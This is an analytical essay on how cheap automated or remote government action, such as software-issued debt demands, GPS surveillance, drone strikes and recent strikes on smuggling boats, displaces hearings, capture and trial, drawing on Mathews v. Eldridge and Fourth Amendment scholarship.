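# How cheap automated decisions displace slow legal procedures in government

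## What due process is, and how the cost of acting protects it

Due process is the steps a government must follow before or after it takes something from a person: notice, a chance to answer, an impartial decision-maker, reasons and a way to appeal. Criminal trials are the most familiar example, but due process also applies to ordinary administration. In the United States, an agency that stops a disability payment or revokes a driving licence has to give the person some kind of hearing.

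Investigations, hearings and trials take staff and time, so officials have always had reasons to look for a quicker way of reaching the same kind of decision. A new capability sometimes gives them one. Software can compare two sets of records overnight and print a demand for every mismatch. An armed drone can kill a suspect whom soldiers would otherwise have to capture and a court would have to try. When a fast option like these becomes cheaper, officials may use the slow procedure less, which is called crowding out.

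Critics have made this charge about air strikes, automated welfare debts, fraud findings, risk scores in criminal courts and the mass cancellation of visas and grants. Judging it requires knowing how courts decide how much process is enough, and how cost affects that decision.

### How much process is enough

The most demanding list of due process requirements in American law comes from Goldberg v. Kelly, a 1970 case in which the Supreme Court required states to hold a hearing before cutting off someone's welfare. The state had to give the recipient timely notice with reasons, and let them confront hostile witnesses, present their case in person, and hire a lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial, decide only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and explain the result.

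Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend that list to disability benefits, and the test it used has governed the question since. Eldridge had received disability payments since 1968. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire. After getting reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, the agency wrote to him that he seemed to have recovered, gave its reasons, and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that the agency already had enough to show he was disabled. In July the Social Security Administration told him that his payments would end that month. He could still ask for reconsideration and then for a hearing before a judge, but the payments would stop first. He sued to get a hearing before the cutoff, won in two lower courts, and lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to two.

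The majority weighed three things: what the person stands to lose; the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would take. As a simplified formula, let p be the chance of a wrongful decision without the safeguard, q the chance with it, L the person's loss from a wrongful decision, and C the extra cost of the safeguard per case. The government owes the safeguard when (p − q) × L is greater than C. The law is less exact than this, because the Supreme Court put no numbers into its test and warned that financial cost alone is "not a controlling weight".

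Eldridge lost on each count. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so the majority assumed that a disabled worker would usually have other support. The decision to end benefits depended mostly on written medical reports, so a hearing would add less than it would in a welfare case. Hearings on demand would also be expensive, because nearly everyone would ask for one if payments continued in the meantime. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the point about limited hardship speculative. In this case, he wrote, a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridge home and creditors had repossessed the furniture, leaving the parents and children to sleep in one bed. The government itself said that a hearing decision came more than a year after benefits were cut off.

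The two sides also disputed how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters noted that 58.6% of the reconsideration decisions that people appealed were reversed. As a share of all benefit denials, reversals were 12.2%, or 3.3% once the government excluded those made at the reconsideration stage, which came quickly. The Supreme Court gave these numbers little weight, partly because claimants could add new medical evidence on appeal. The two lower figures also count a denial as correct whenever the person gave up, a weakness that matters for any system with few appeals.

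Although the Court did not discuss it, C depends on the alternative, because it is a difference between two ways of deciding. If the only way to establish a debt is for an officer to go through the file, the officer's time is part of the cost of collecting, and skipping it means collecting nothing. Once software can issue the demand cheaply, the same hour of the officer's time looks like an optional extra that someone has to justify. The safeguard looks more expensive because the alternative has become cheaper, even though the officer's pay has not changed.

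In principle, the other side of the formula can account for this, because error-prone software raises p and so makes checking more valuable. But that works only if somebody knows the error rate. Staff costs appear in a budget every year, while wrongful decisions come to light only when people contest them. The majority in Mathews also gave substantial weight to officials' good-faith belief that their own procedures were fair.

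### Expense as an unwritten limit

Cost also protects people more crudely, by limiting how many of them a government can act against. The best figures come from police surveillance. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated the cost for federal agents to follow one suspect for 28 days by different methods. They took the period from United States v. Jones, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which investigators had attached a GPS device to a man's car. They estimated that an FBI agent cost about $50 an hour in pay and benefits, and a car about $5 an hour to run.

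| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Covert pursuit with five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location supplied by the carrier | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

The beeper saves some money, but two agents still have to sit in a car around the clock. A GPS device makes that unnecessary. Its $240 cost consists of a monthly service fee of about $40 and four hours of agents' time to install and remove the device. A million dollars pays for tailing five people with cars for four weeks, or tracking more than 4,000 people with GPS. The prices date from roughly 2009 to 2013 and leave out equipment and the time agents spend reading the results, so the ratios are rough, but the 770-to-one gap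 between cars and GPS would still be large even if the estimates were well off.

With the cars, somebody had to decide that this particular suspect was worth spending $184,800 on. Justice Alito made the same point in Jones when he wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani connect this to the legal scholar Harry Surden's idea of structural rights, which are protections that exist because an intrusion is physically or technically hard to carry out, even if the law allows it. People rely on these protections without noticing, and a new device can remove them even though no legislature has voted to do so.

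Something similar plausibly holds for benefits and debts. If establishing a debt takes an officer an afternoon, the agency has a reason to pursue the debts that look large and certain. Unlike the expense of surveillance, though, the expense of a hearing also pays for a check on errors. The expense of using five cars to follow someone kept the number of people followed small, but it did not protect the person being followed. Cheaper tracking therefore removes the limit on numbers without making the location data less accurate. An agency that saves money by having nobody read the file removes both that limit and the check on errors.

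Recent writers on AI use the word "friction" for the effort and expense of acting. In *Levels of Friction*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that friction is bad by default, since most paperwork only wastes people's time. But he calls some of it "load bearing", meaning that an institution would break if a certain act stopped being a nuisance. In one of his examples, courts can cope with the number of lawsuits they get because suing is slow and expensive, and cheap AI filings might swamp them. In *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, a companion piece to a conversation with the security writer, Gao treats selective friction as a pillar of democracy because it forces deliberation. Gao also says that some friction does plain harm, such as language barriers that keep citizens away from public services.

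Neither writer has a way to measure which frictions are protective. Expense is a weak safeguard because it protects cheats as well as honest claimants, and it fails whenever an agency has money to spend or is determined enough to act. Its advantage was that officials could not easily waive it.

### Whether courts make up for the lost cost

Orin Kerr, a law professor, has argued that courts do replace limits of this kind, at least for the police. *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) tries to explain why American case law on searches looks arbitrary. The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", but police need a warrant to search a house and not a car, and to point a heat sensor at a house but not to photograph it from an aeroplane. Kerr argues that judges have been trying to keep the balance of power between police and public steady.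 They tighten the rules when a new tool makes evidence much easier to get, and loosen them when a new tool helps criminals, as the car did. In Kerr's account, the rules look arbitrary because they are the result of many such corrections, most of which judges made by intuition.

Bankston and Soltani proposed that using a new technique should count as a search if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. GPS tracking is well within that threshold, at nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper, but a beeper falls short because it is less than three times cheaper than following someone with five cars. These results match the Supreme Court's decisions about the use of each on public roads, although they admit that the choice of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

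Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objected that the balance has no fixed starting point. On Kerr's own reading of the heat-sensor case, the majority compared the device with colonial practice and the dissent compared it with modern police tools. The theory gives judges no basis for choosing between these comparisons, so it can support either result. Slobogin added that some leading cases fit the theory badly. The Court left phone companies' records of dialled numbers and banks' records of their customers outside the Fourth Amendment, which gave the police far more information than any earlier investigator could have collected. He also argued that a theory based on an earlier balance is really a form of originalism, the doctrine that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had at its adoption, and so cannot take account of changing views about privacy.

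In *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* (2012), Kerr answered the last charge by defining the baseline as the state of things just before the new technology, not necessarily as it was in 1791. His example was *Jones*, which had been decided in the meantime. One opinion in the case appealed to privacy in the founding era and another to privacy before computers, yet both restricted use of the GPS device. Kerr conceded the other charge, agreeing that the theory frames the argument in a hard case but does not settle who should win.

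That concession limits how much later rulings can support Kerr's theory. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a 2019 robbery of a credit union in Virginia, after which police used a warrant to get Google's location data for phones within 150 metres of the building. The Court held that acquiring the suspect's data was a search. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that a 2018 decision had already covered days or months of phone location records, while the new one dealt with a few hours. The vote was six to three, and the ruling does not ban such warrants, according to Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*. The ruling moves in the direction Kerr describes, but it supports his theory only a little, because the theory was also compatible with the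 opposite result.

Seven years passed between the search and the ruling. Kerr considers such delay healthy because judges who step in before a technology has settled down are likely to get the rule wrong, and he advises the Supreme Court to wait. That may be sound advice for a legal system, but it means that even when courts update the rules, many people will already have been subjected to the new tool under the old ones.

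There is less reason to expect a correction for welfare, debts and licences. Kerr's theory covers searches, where a steep fall in the cost of acting is a reason to add legal protection. Under the Mathews test, the existing protection looks expensive when the alternative becomes cheaper, and a court that cannot see the errors may conclude that the government owes less protection.

### What cheap judging does to ideas of justice

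Slobogin objected that Kerr's theory leaves no room for changing views about privacy. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) argue that a technology can change the values by which people judge legal rules, and that AI adjudication is likely to change ideas of justice in this way. The usual account covers only how lawmakers update the rules after technology changes. Re and Solow-Niederman distinguish equitable justice, in which a judge uses discretion and moral judgement on the case at hand, from codified justice, which puts standardised rules ahead of discretion. AI adjudication offers efficiency and at least the appearance of impartiality, and it suits codified justice, so its use both encourages a shift towards standardised rules and benefits from that shift. According to the law-review site Jotwell's summary of the mechanism, codified justice is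 expected to be cheap while equitable justice is expensive, and firms with systems to sell will emphasise this difference.

Re and Solow-Niederman expect several harms, among them a legal system that people find harder to understand and feel less part of. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, adds that rules become harder to change once they are in software, which could slow the ordinary development of the law.

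This is a prediction, and the paper does not present the shift as inevitable. The trend is not new either. The paper cites federal sentencing guidelines and the grids that officials use to decide disability benefits, and the majority in Mathews had already preferred written medical reports to hearing the man in person. Codified justice also has real attractions, especially for anyone whose case has gone to a careless or hostile official. Still, if the prediction is right, the shift weakens the defences described so far. People who have come to think of fairness as consistency will not much miss the hearing, and a court looking for the balance that existed before the latest technology will find that earlier technology had already changed it.

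### Three forms of crowding out

A slow procedure can be displaced without being repealed. In the simplest case, officials skip it and act without a hearing before or after. This is the easiest form of displacement to recognise and usually the easiest to challenge, because the law still requires the step they skipped.

Officials can also act first and hold the procedure afterwards, so the person loses the money and can contest the loss only later. Eldridge's case shows that this doesn't require a computer. It can be reasonable when the decision is usually right, the wait is short and the person can survive it. But the agency no longer has to make its case before acting. Instead, the person has to find the appeal form, meet the deadline and often produce the evidence, and those who can't manage this lose even if they were in the right.

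Displacement is hardest to detect when the procedure survives as a formality. The letter goes out with an officer's name on the decision, but nobody has examined anything. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Another is a long queue of files. An automated decision is therefore best understood as one that software makes, or one that a person issues without really examining what the software proposed. Many governments rely on human sign-off, a rule that a person must approve the machine's proposal before it takes effect, but it takes evidence to establish whether that person gives the proposal any thought.

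### What the fast option costs the agency

An invented example shows why an agency might make the switch without ill will. Software has flagged 100 files as possible overpayments. In 70 of them the person owes 1,000, and in the other 30 the person owes nothing. An officer can check a file for 200 and is always right. The agency can instead send all 100 people a demand, at a cost of 2 each, and everyone who does not appeal pays. Each appeal costs the agency 500, and anyone who owes nothing and appeals will win.

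| What the agency does | Money it keeps | Its costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every file by hand | 70,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Sends automated demands; 3 of the 30 appeal | 97,000 | 1,700 | 95,300 |
| Sends automated demands; all 30 appeal | 70,000 | 15,200 | 54,800 |
| The same, and pays each of the 30 compensation of 1,000 | 70,000 | 45,200 | 24,800 |

If three people appeal, the fast option nearly doubles the agency's gain, to 95,300, of which about 27,000 comes from people who owed nothing. Adding a formality changes very little. If a clerk approves each demand without reading it, at a cost of 10 per file, the agency still nets 94,300, and the same 30 people who owed nothing get the letter.

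The Mathews formula gives a different answer from the agency's accounts because it includes the loss to the person wrongly charged, which the accounts leave out. Checking by hand costs 198 more per file than sending a demand. It lowers the chance of a wrongful charge from 30% to zero, and a wrongful charge costs the person 1,000, so the benefit is 300 per file. Because that exceeds the added cost, the formula requires the government to check by hand.

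The error statistics would not reveal the problem either. All three appeals succeeded, so the reversal rate is 100% of appealed cases but only 3% of all demands, which is close to the figure the government put forward in Mathews. The true error rate is 30%. A 3% reversal rate is therefore compatible with errors on this scale, though this does not show that the disability programme was hiding that many.

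Appeals alone do not make checking the files cheaper than the fast option. Even if every wrongly charged person appeals and wins, the fast option is still cheaper by 4,800. Checking becomes cheaper only if the agency also compensates the people it wrongly charged. If all 30 come forward, any compensation above 160 each is enough. If only three come forward and the agency compensates only them, it must pay each more than 15,100, about fifteen times the original demand.

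## Air strikes in place of capture and trial

Between 2001 and 2024 the United States killed several thousand people in air strikes outside recognised battlefields, mostly in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Many of the strikes came from drones, whose crews may be thousands of miles away. Before 2001 the US government had usually tried to arrest members of al-Qaeda and put them on trial, so critics argue that quick strikes displaced slow legal procedures. Since September 2025 critics have said the same about US strikes on suspected smuggling boats, whose crews the Coast Guard used to arrest. Because the strikes kill people, mistakes in either campaign cannot be corrected on appeal.

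### Strikes, deaths and captures

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 57 strikes in the three countries under George W. Bush and 563 under Barack Obama, about ten times as many (*Obama's covert drone war in numbers*, 2017).

| Presidency | Strikes in Pakistan | Strikes in Yemen and Somalia | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, 2001–2009 | 51 | 6 | 7 |
| Obama, 2009–2017 | 373 | 190 to 217 | 70 to 74 |
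| Trump, 2017–2021 | 13 | up to 450 | up to 116 |
| Biden, 2021–2025 | none recorded | 51 | 13 |

The first two rows use the Bureau's figures. For the later presidents, the Pakistan and Somalia counts come from the think tank New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) and *So This Is What ‘America First’ Looks Like*. The Yemen count for 2017 to 2020 comes from the monitoring group Airwars, as reported in The Daily Beast's *Trump Escalated Obama’s War in Yemen*, and includes some ground fighting. Biden's row covers only Somalia. Just Security's *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* reports that the United States has not confirmed a strike on al-Qaeda in Yemen since 2020, so the table omits any secret strikes there since then.

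The Bureau's country totals for the Obama years add up to between 3,108 and 4,935 deaths, of which 384 to 807 were civilians. For 2009 to 2015, the government reported 473 strikes that killed between 64 and 116 civilians (Zenko, 2016, *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data*), while the Bureau recorded 380 to 801 civilian deaths. Part of the gap may come from how officials counted. Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar who supports the strikes, wrote in Brookings' *Why Drones Work* that the government treated every man of military age in the blast area as a combatant unless later evidence cleared him, and that collecting such evidence was not a priority.

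Captures appear to have fallen as air strikes increased. *Truth Within the Rubble* (Baxter, 2014), a master's thesis by a US Army officer, reports that the Bush administration held 779 people at Guantánamo Bay and sent another 136 into secret or foreign detention, compared with 10 foreign suspects captured under Obama. Defense One (2013) reported that only a handful of people had been brought to the United States for trial, while roughly 3,000 had reportedly been killed.

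These comparisons exaggerate the change, because many of the Guantánamo prisoners came from the war in Afghanistan. John Brennan, then Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy* (2012) that captures by US forces acting alone outside war zones had been "exceedingly rare" since 2001. If so, drones could not have replaced many such captures. Foreign partners made most of the arrests and continued to do so.

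### How officials approved a target

Approving a strike took a good deal of officials' time. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* reconstructed the process from a leaked Pentagon study of operations in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Intelligence staff in a special operations task force assembled the case against a suspect and condensed it into a profile known as a "baseball card". The profile went to the regional military command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defence secretary and the president's senior security advisers, and finally to the president. Once the president approved the name, the task force had 60 days to strike. The strike itself also needed the agreement of the regional command, the US ambassador, the CIA's station chief and, in principle, the host government, any of which could stop it.

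The CIA ran its own strikes under separate rules. Early in Obama's presidency, the White House ruled that only the agency's director could approve them. As director, Leon Panetta personally approved about 200 strikes in Pakistan in little more than two years, according to Zenko's *Demanding CIA Accountability for Drone Strikes*.

The Obama administration argued that this internal vetting was a form of due process. It had several levels of review and could end in a refusal. But the suspect got no notice and no chance to answer, and everyone who weighed the evidence belonged to the executive branch, which was proposing the strike. The Pentagon's diagram of the process had no step for considering capture, although staff may have discussed it while building the case. The 60-day limit also added pressure to strike. A former special operations officer told The Intercept that analysts had to start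 the case again if the time ran out.

Many of the people killed had not been through even this process. At the end of June 2012 there were 16 approved targets in Yemen and four in Somalia. Yet the Bureau recorded at least 54 US attacks in Yemen in 2011 and 2012, which killed at least 293 people, 55 of them civilians. Some died because they were near a target. Others probably died in signature strikes, in which the United States attacks unidentified people because they act the way militants are thought to act.

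### What a capture would have required

To capture a suspect, the government needed soldiers on the ground, somewhere to hold the prisoner and, for a trial, evidence that a court would accept.

A raid puts more people at risk than a drone strike does. The soldiers need a second force ready to rescue them, whereas a drone can fly away from trouble, and nobody dies if someone shoots it down. Brookings' *Captures vs. Drones* made this comparison after US forces attempted two raids on one weekend in October 2013. In Tripoli they seized Abu Anas al-Libi, who was under indictment for the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in Africa. In Somalia they left without capturing their target, partly because they met more civilians than expected. Raids can also anger the host country more than strikes do, as Pakistan's reaction to the killing of Osama bin Laden showed.

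Obama ordered the closure of Guantánamo, and Congress blocked almost all transfers of people captured abroad to the United States. This left the administration with no politically acceptable place to hold anyone, according to a Hoover Institution essay. In 2011 the Navy captured Ahmed Warsame, a Somali commander, at sea. Interrogators questioned him aboard ship before prosecutors brought him to New York, where he pleaded guilty. According to the essay, this approach was unlikely to work often.

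Evidence was another obstacle. Byman pointed out that much of the material against suspects was inadmissible or would expose the government's sources if prosecutors used it. Many targets had not been indicted.

The Pentagon study recommended more captures because prisoners and their papers yield intelligence. A trial can also find that the government was wrong about part of its case. US forces seized Ahmed Abu Khatallah in Libya in 2014 over the attack on the American mission in Benghazi. In 2017 a jury convicted him on four counts and acquitted him of murder, a charge nobody would have tested if he had died in a strike.

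Figures from Afghanistan suggest that raids could work well where the United States had troops and prisons nearby, which it lacked in remote parts of Yemen and Pakistan. *On the Limitations of Air-Power for Counter-Insurgency/ Counter-Terror Operations* (al-Gharbi, 2015) summarises leaked results from an operation called Haymaker. In 27 ground missions, US forces killed 13 of their intended targets and two other people, captured 61 people and suffered no casualties. In 27 air strikes, they killed 19 targets and captured nobody.

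### Why the strikes increased

In *Kill or Capture* (2012), the journalist Daniel Klaidman argued that having nowhere to hold suspects gave officials a reason to kill them. Baxter found that strikes had started to increase before Obama ordered Guantánamo and the CIA's secret prisons closed in January 2009. Bush authorised 18 strikes outside Iraq and Afghanistan from 2001 to 2007 and 37 in 2008 alone, an increase that Obama's order cannot explain. Strikes in Pakistan then rose to 54 in 2009 and 128 in 2010, which seems to fit Klaidman's argument.

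Detention had, however, been getting more troublesome for years before Obama's order. In 2004, 2006 and June 2008 the Supreme Court ruled for Guantánamo prisoners who wanted to challenge their detention or the military commissions set up to try them, and the last new prisoner arrived there in March 2008. The CIA's inspector general had criticised the agency's interrogations in May 2004. Zenko's *Why Did the CIA Stop Torturing and Start Killing?* drew on the reporter Mark Mazzetti to connect that criticism with the agency's turn from capturing suspects in Pakistan to killing them. If the trouble with detention began this early, the detention argument is consistent with a rise in strikes before 2009. But it still leaves a gap of almost four years after the inspector general's criticism, because the CIA made only about ten strikes in Pakistan before 2008.

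A shortage of drones helps to explain the delay. Baxter found that until about 2008 there were too few armed drones, and too few bases within range, for a large campaign. In January 2008 the Bush administration also reached an agreement with Pakistan that allowed more strikes, including signature strikes. With more aircraft and a much wider class of permitted targets, the United States could quickly increase the number of strikes.

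The number of strikes depended on more than their cost, though. Strikes in Pakistan fell from 128 in 2010 to three in 2016, and the yearly average across all three countries fell by almost 90% between Trump's first term and Biden's. Drones had not become more expensive, but presidents had different aims, the war in Afghanistan was winding down, and some groups had lost many of their leaders.

Byman explains the strikes by arguing that capture was seldom possible where they happened. Evidence from Afghanistan, where soldiers could reach suspects and hold them, supports him. Special operations raids there rose from 675 in 2009 to about 2,200 in 2011, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings*, and the Pentagon said that about 90% ended without a shot. Raids therefore multiplied where capture was possible, during the same years that strikes multiplied elsewhere. But the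 terrain of Pakistan and Yemen was as difficult in 2005 as in 2010, so it cannot explain why strikes increased when they did. Whether a raid seems feasible also depends on the alternative. Officials may think a dangerous raid is worth trying if the suspect will otherwise escape, but reckless if an armed drone is overhead.

The low price of drones does not explain why the US killed Saleh Ali Nabhan instead of capturing him, because the attack used helicopters. The FBI wanted Nabhan over the embassy bombings, and in September 2009 US helicopters attacked his car in Somalia. According to the news report *U.S. emphasizes targeted killings over captures*, planners had prepared an option to take him alive, and a helicopter landed after the attack so that soldiers could collect remains for a DNA test. A senior officer said that the military had wanted a prisoner, and that the lack of a detention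 policy made such decisions harder. Other officials stressed the danger of keeping troops on the ground, recalling the 18 soldiers who died in Somalia in 1993.

Most of the people killed in air strikes probably would not have been captured otherwise. Of roughly 887 people killed in Yemen and Somalia between 2008 and 2013, Baxter found 688 listed only as "militant" or "unknown". Before 2008 the United States had mostly ignored people of that rank outside Iraq and Afghanistan. Drones removed a limit on how many people it could target, as GPS devices did for police surveillance, so it began to strike people it had never considered worth a raid.

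The case for displacement is stronger for senior suspects. Baxter followed 40 people whom the United States had indicted for al-Qaeda plots and attacks between 1993 and 2000. Courts had convicted 20 of them before September 2001. By April 2014, 14 of the other 20 were dead and two had been sent to Guantánamo. Prosecutors had been ready to try these 20, so a lack of evidence does not explain why so few reached a courtroom. But they had also been the hardest to catch, so the two groups are not fully comparable.

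Terrorism trials also continued. Baxter counted 62 federal convictions on terrorism charges from 2001 to 2007 and about 150 from 2008 to early 2014. When officials wanted captives enough, they accepted the extra risk of capturing them. The Washington Times (2013) reported that strikes had dropped that year while intelligence agencies wanted more prisoners to question. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. raids in Libya, Somalia reflect shift away from drone strikes* (2013) noted that in the failed Somali raid, commanders sent Navy SEALs against a house they could have bombed.

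The dates and numbers are consistent with the view that the supply of drones made a large campaign possible, while legal trouble over detention made killing more attractive for the minority of targets the government would have liked to question. It is fair to say that strikes crowded out capture and trial for that minority, but not for most of the people killed.

### Rules that presidents set for themselves

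In May 2013 Obama issued guidance for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. A target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. Obama said that the high threshold for killing an American citizen would now also apply to foreigners.

In 2017 Trump replaced this guidance with looser rules, which dropped the requirement of an imminent threat to Americans and ended White House review of individual targets. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the number in the year before. Biden temporarily restored the requirement for White House approval in early 2021, and permanent rules in October 2022 required the president to approve names and again made capture the preferred option.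 Trump loosened the limits again in 2025. *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (Weiss, 2026), in FDD's Long War Journal, reports 48 strikes in Somalia during Biden's term and at least 207 between Trump's return and July 2026. It also reports that local commanders can now authorise strikes.

Strikes rose each time a president relaxed the rules. This does not prove that the rules had limited strikes, because a president who wants fewer strikes will also write stricter rules. In Pakistan, strikes began to fall in 2011, well before the guidance. A presidential policy gives little protection to the person affected, since no suspect could enforce the preference for capture and the next president could cancel it without asking Congress.

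The Hoover essay went further, arguing that there was never any duty to try capture first. Under the laws of war, a state may kill an enemy fighter without a warning or an offer of surrender, whether or not it has a prison available. The essay also argued that a believable promise to prefer capture would lead suspects to prepare for raids, making the raids deadlier. Its legal argument depends on the claim that the United States was at war with these groups wherever their members were. Many human rights lawyers reject that claim. They hold that ordinary human rights law applied in places such as Yemen, and that it permits killing only as a last resort against an immediate danger to life.

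### What courts did, and what they might have done

In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi asked a US federal court to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, a US-born preacher in Yemen whom officials accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, ruling that the father had no standing to bring his son's claim and that the decision belonged to the political branches. Bates remarked that it was odd for the government to need a judge's approval to tap an American's phone overseas when, by the government's own argument, no judge could examine a decision to kill him.

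A drone killed al-Aulaqi in September 2011, along with another American, Samir Khan. Two weeks later a strike killed al-Aulaqi's 16-year-old son, Abdulrahman, whom the government said it had not specifically targeted. The families sued the responsible officials for damages. In 2014 Judge Rosemary Collyer accepted that a court could hear such a case, but dismissed this one because the law did not allow damages for these deaths. Like the first suit, which had come too early, it ended without a ruling on the merits.

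The Justice Department accepted that al-Aulaqi had due process rights. Its lawyers used the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the disability benefits case, to decide how much process the government owed such a citizen. Their paper, which leaked in 2013, concluded that no hearing was necessary if a senior official found an imminent threat, capture was infeasible and the strike complied with the laws of war. Under the paper's definition, a threat could be "imminent" without evidence of a particular attack in the near future. Eldridge had at least received a letter, been able to answer it and kept the right to a later hearing. Wittes (2016), who has generally defended the legality of the strikes, described outside oversight of decisions to kill American suspects as thin.

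In 2013, some senators suggested a special court, which the press called a drone court, modeled on the secret court that approves national security wiretaps. Government lawyers would present the evidence against a person, and a judge would decide whether to allow the name on the list. Supporters wanted someone outside the executive to check the evidence before the person was killed. Opponents replied that the judge would hear only one side, and that judges should not approve military targets in advance. If the court approved nearly everything, it would make the killings seem legitimate without doing much to test whether they were. The law professor Stephen Vladeck and others preferred a court that would hear damages claims afterwards, when there is time for argument and the family can take part. Obama promised to review such ideas, but Congress created neither court.

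Israel's Supreme Court had already gone further. In December 2006, in *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*, it ruled on the army's killing of suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. The judges refused either to ban the practice or to approve it in general, and made the lawfulness of each killing depend on four conditions:

- The army must have well-founded information about the person's identity and activities, and it carries the burden of proof.
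- It may not kill a person whom it could arrest, question and try, unless an arrest would put soldiers or civilians in too much danger.
- After each strike there must be a thorough and independent inquiry, with compensation for innocent people in suitable cases.
- The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate to the military advantage.

The court noted that arrest would often be practical where the army controlled the territory. Control of territory also distinguishes Afghanistan from Yemen in the American figures.

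The court accepted that an urgent strike leaves no time for a hearing, and moved part of the procedure to after the strike. It is not clear how much this achieved. In 2008 the newspaper *Haaretz* published army documents suggesting that commanders had approved killings in the West Bank where an arrest might have been possible. An official inquiry into a 2002 bombing in Gaza, which had killed a Hamas commander and at least 13 civilians, did not report until 2011. It blamed faulty intelligence and recommended no prosecutions. Still, the army had to answer for a particular decision in a way that American officials did not.

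### The boat strikes since September 2025

On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people. The Trump administration said they were smuggling drugs for a Venezuelan gang. More strikes followed there and in the eastern Pacific, and by 20 September 2026, 69 strikes had reportedly killed at least 231 people. A strike on 30 November, the 73rd the government had disclosed, killed six people (Inquisitr, *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat*, 2026). Another on 5 December killed two, raising the Associated Press's count of the dead to at least 248 (Inquisitr, *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean*, 2026). Other counts are slightly higher.

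The military announces most strikes online and says that "confirmed intelligence" tied the boat to trafficking. After the 30 November strike, it gave no names or nationalities. In *US Military Executes Two People in Caribbean Boat Strike*, written for a site that opposes the campaign, DeCamp (2026) says that the Pentagon has published no proof for any of the boats.

Under the established procedure, a patrol aircraft found a suspected smuggling boat, a Coast Guard helicopter shot out its engines if the crew would not stop, and a boarding party searched it and tested the cargo. Prosecutors could then charge the crew in an American court under the Maritime Drug Law Enforcement Act of 1986. A conviction for a large load of cocaine usually means years in prison.

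The Coast Guard continued to capture suspected smugglers at sea during the strikes, which makes it hard to argue that capture was infeasible. In an eastern Pacific operation that began in August 2025, it seized more than 100,000 pounds of cocaine and detained 86 suspects in about two months. Prosecution had weakened earlier, for reasons unrelated to the strikes. In February 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to concentrate on cartel leaders and largely stop charging low-level crew caught at sea.

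Boardings also give a rough idea of how often suspicion is wrong. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican critic of the strikes, has cited Coast Guard figures in which between a fifth and a quarter of the boats searched had no drugs. If that rate applied to the first 73 strikes, 15 to 18 of the boats were carrying none. The true number may be lower, because the military may pick its targets on better intelligence than the Coast Guard needs for a search. Unlike a boarding party, which releases the crew if it finds nothing, a missile destroys the boat and most of the evidence.

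Even where the suspicion was right, the dead could be low-level crew. In November 2025 Associated Press reporters in Venezuelan coastal villages identified several of them. Relatives and neighbours said most had been running drugs, but they were labourers, fishermen and a motorcycle taxi driver who crewed the boats for a few hundred dollars a trip.

### A change of legal category

The United States began its strikes on smugglers' boats in 2025, after the government changed the legal category of the crews. In February it designated several cartels and gangs as terrorist organisations, and that autumn it told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with them and that the smugglers were "unlawful combatants". A fall in cost cannot explain the timing, because armed drones could have sunk speedboats at any time in the previous two decades, and the United States had tracked smugglers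 at sea for even longer. The strikes are also remote rather than automated. As far as is publicly known, officers choose the boats. Software proposes targets in some other campaigns, but it is not known to do so in this one.

The administration argues that the cartels are organised armed groups whose drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so the president may use force against them in self-defence. On this view, the military may kill on sight people whom the police would have to arrest. Critics, including many former military and State Department lawyers, reply that selling drugs is a crime, not an armed attack, and that the crews are not fighting anyone. A terrorist designation allows the government to freeze assets and prosecute supporters, but it does not authorise force. Congress authorised force against those responsible for the September 2001 attacks but has passed no such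 law against the cartels. These critics say the killings are murder if there is no armed conflict. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has also said that the strikes violate international law.

Distance did help the administration with one legal obstacle, the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. When that deadline approached in the autumn of 2025, the administration said it did not apply because the crews could not endanger American forces. The Obama administration had made a similar argument about its air campaign in Libya in 2011. On this reading, a president has less need of Congress's consent when the method of killing is safer for the forces using it.

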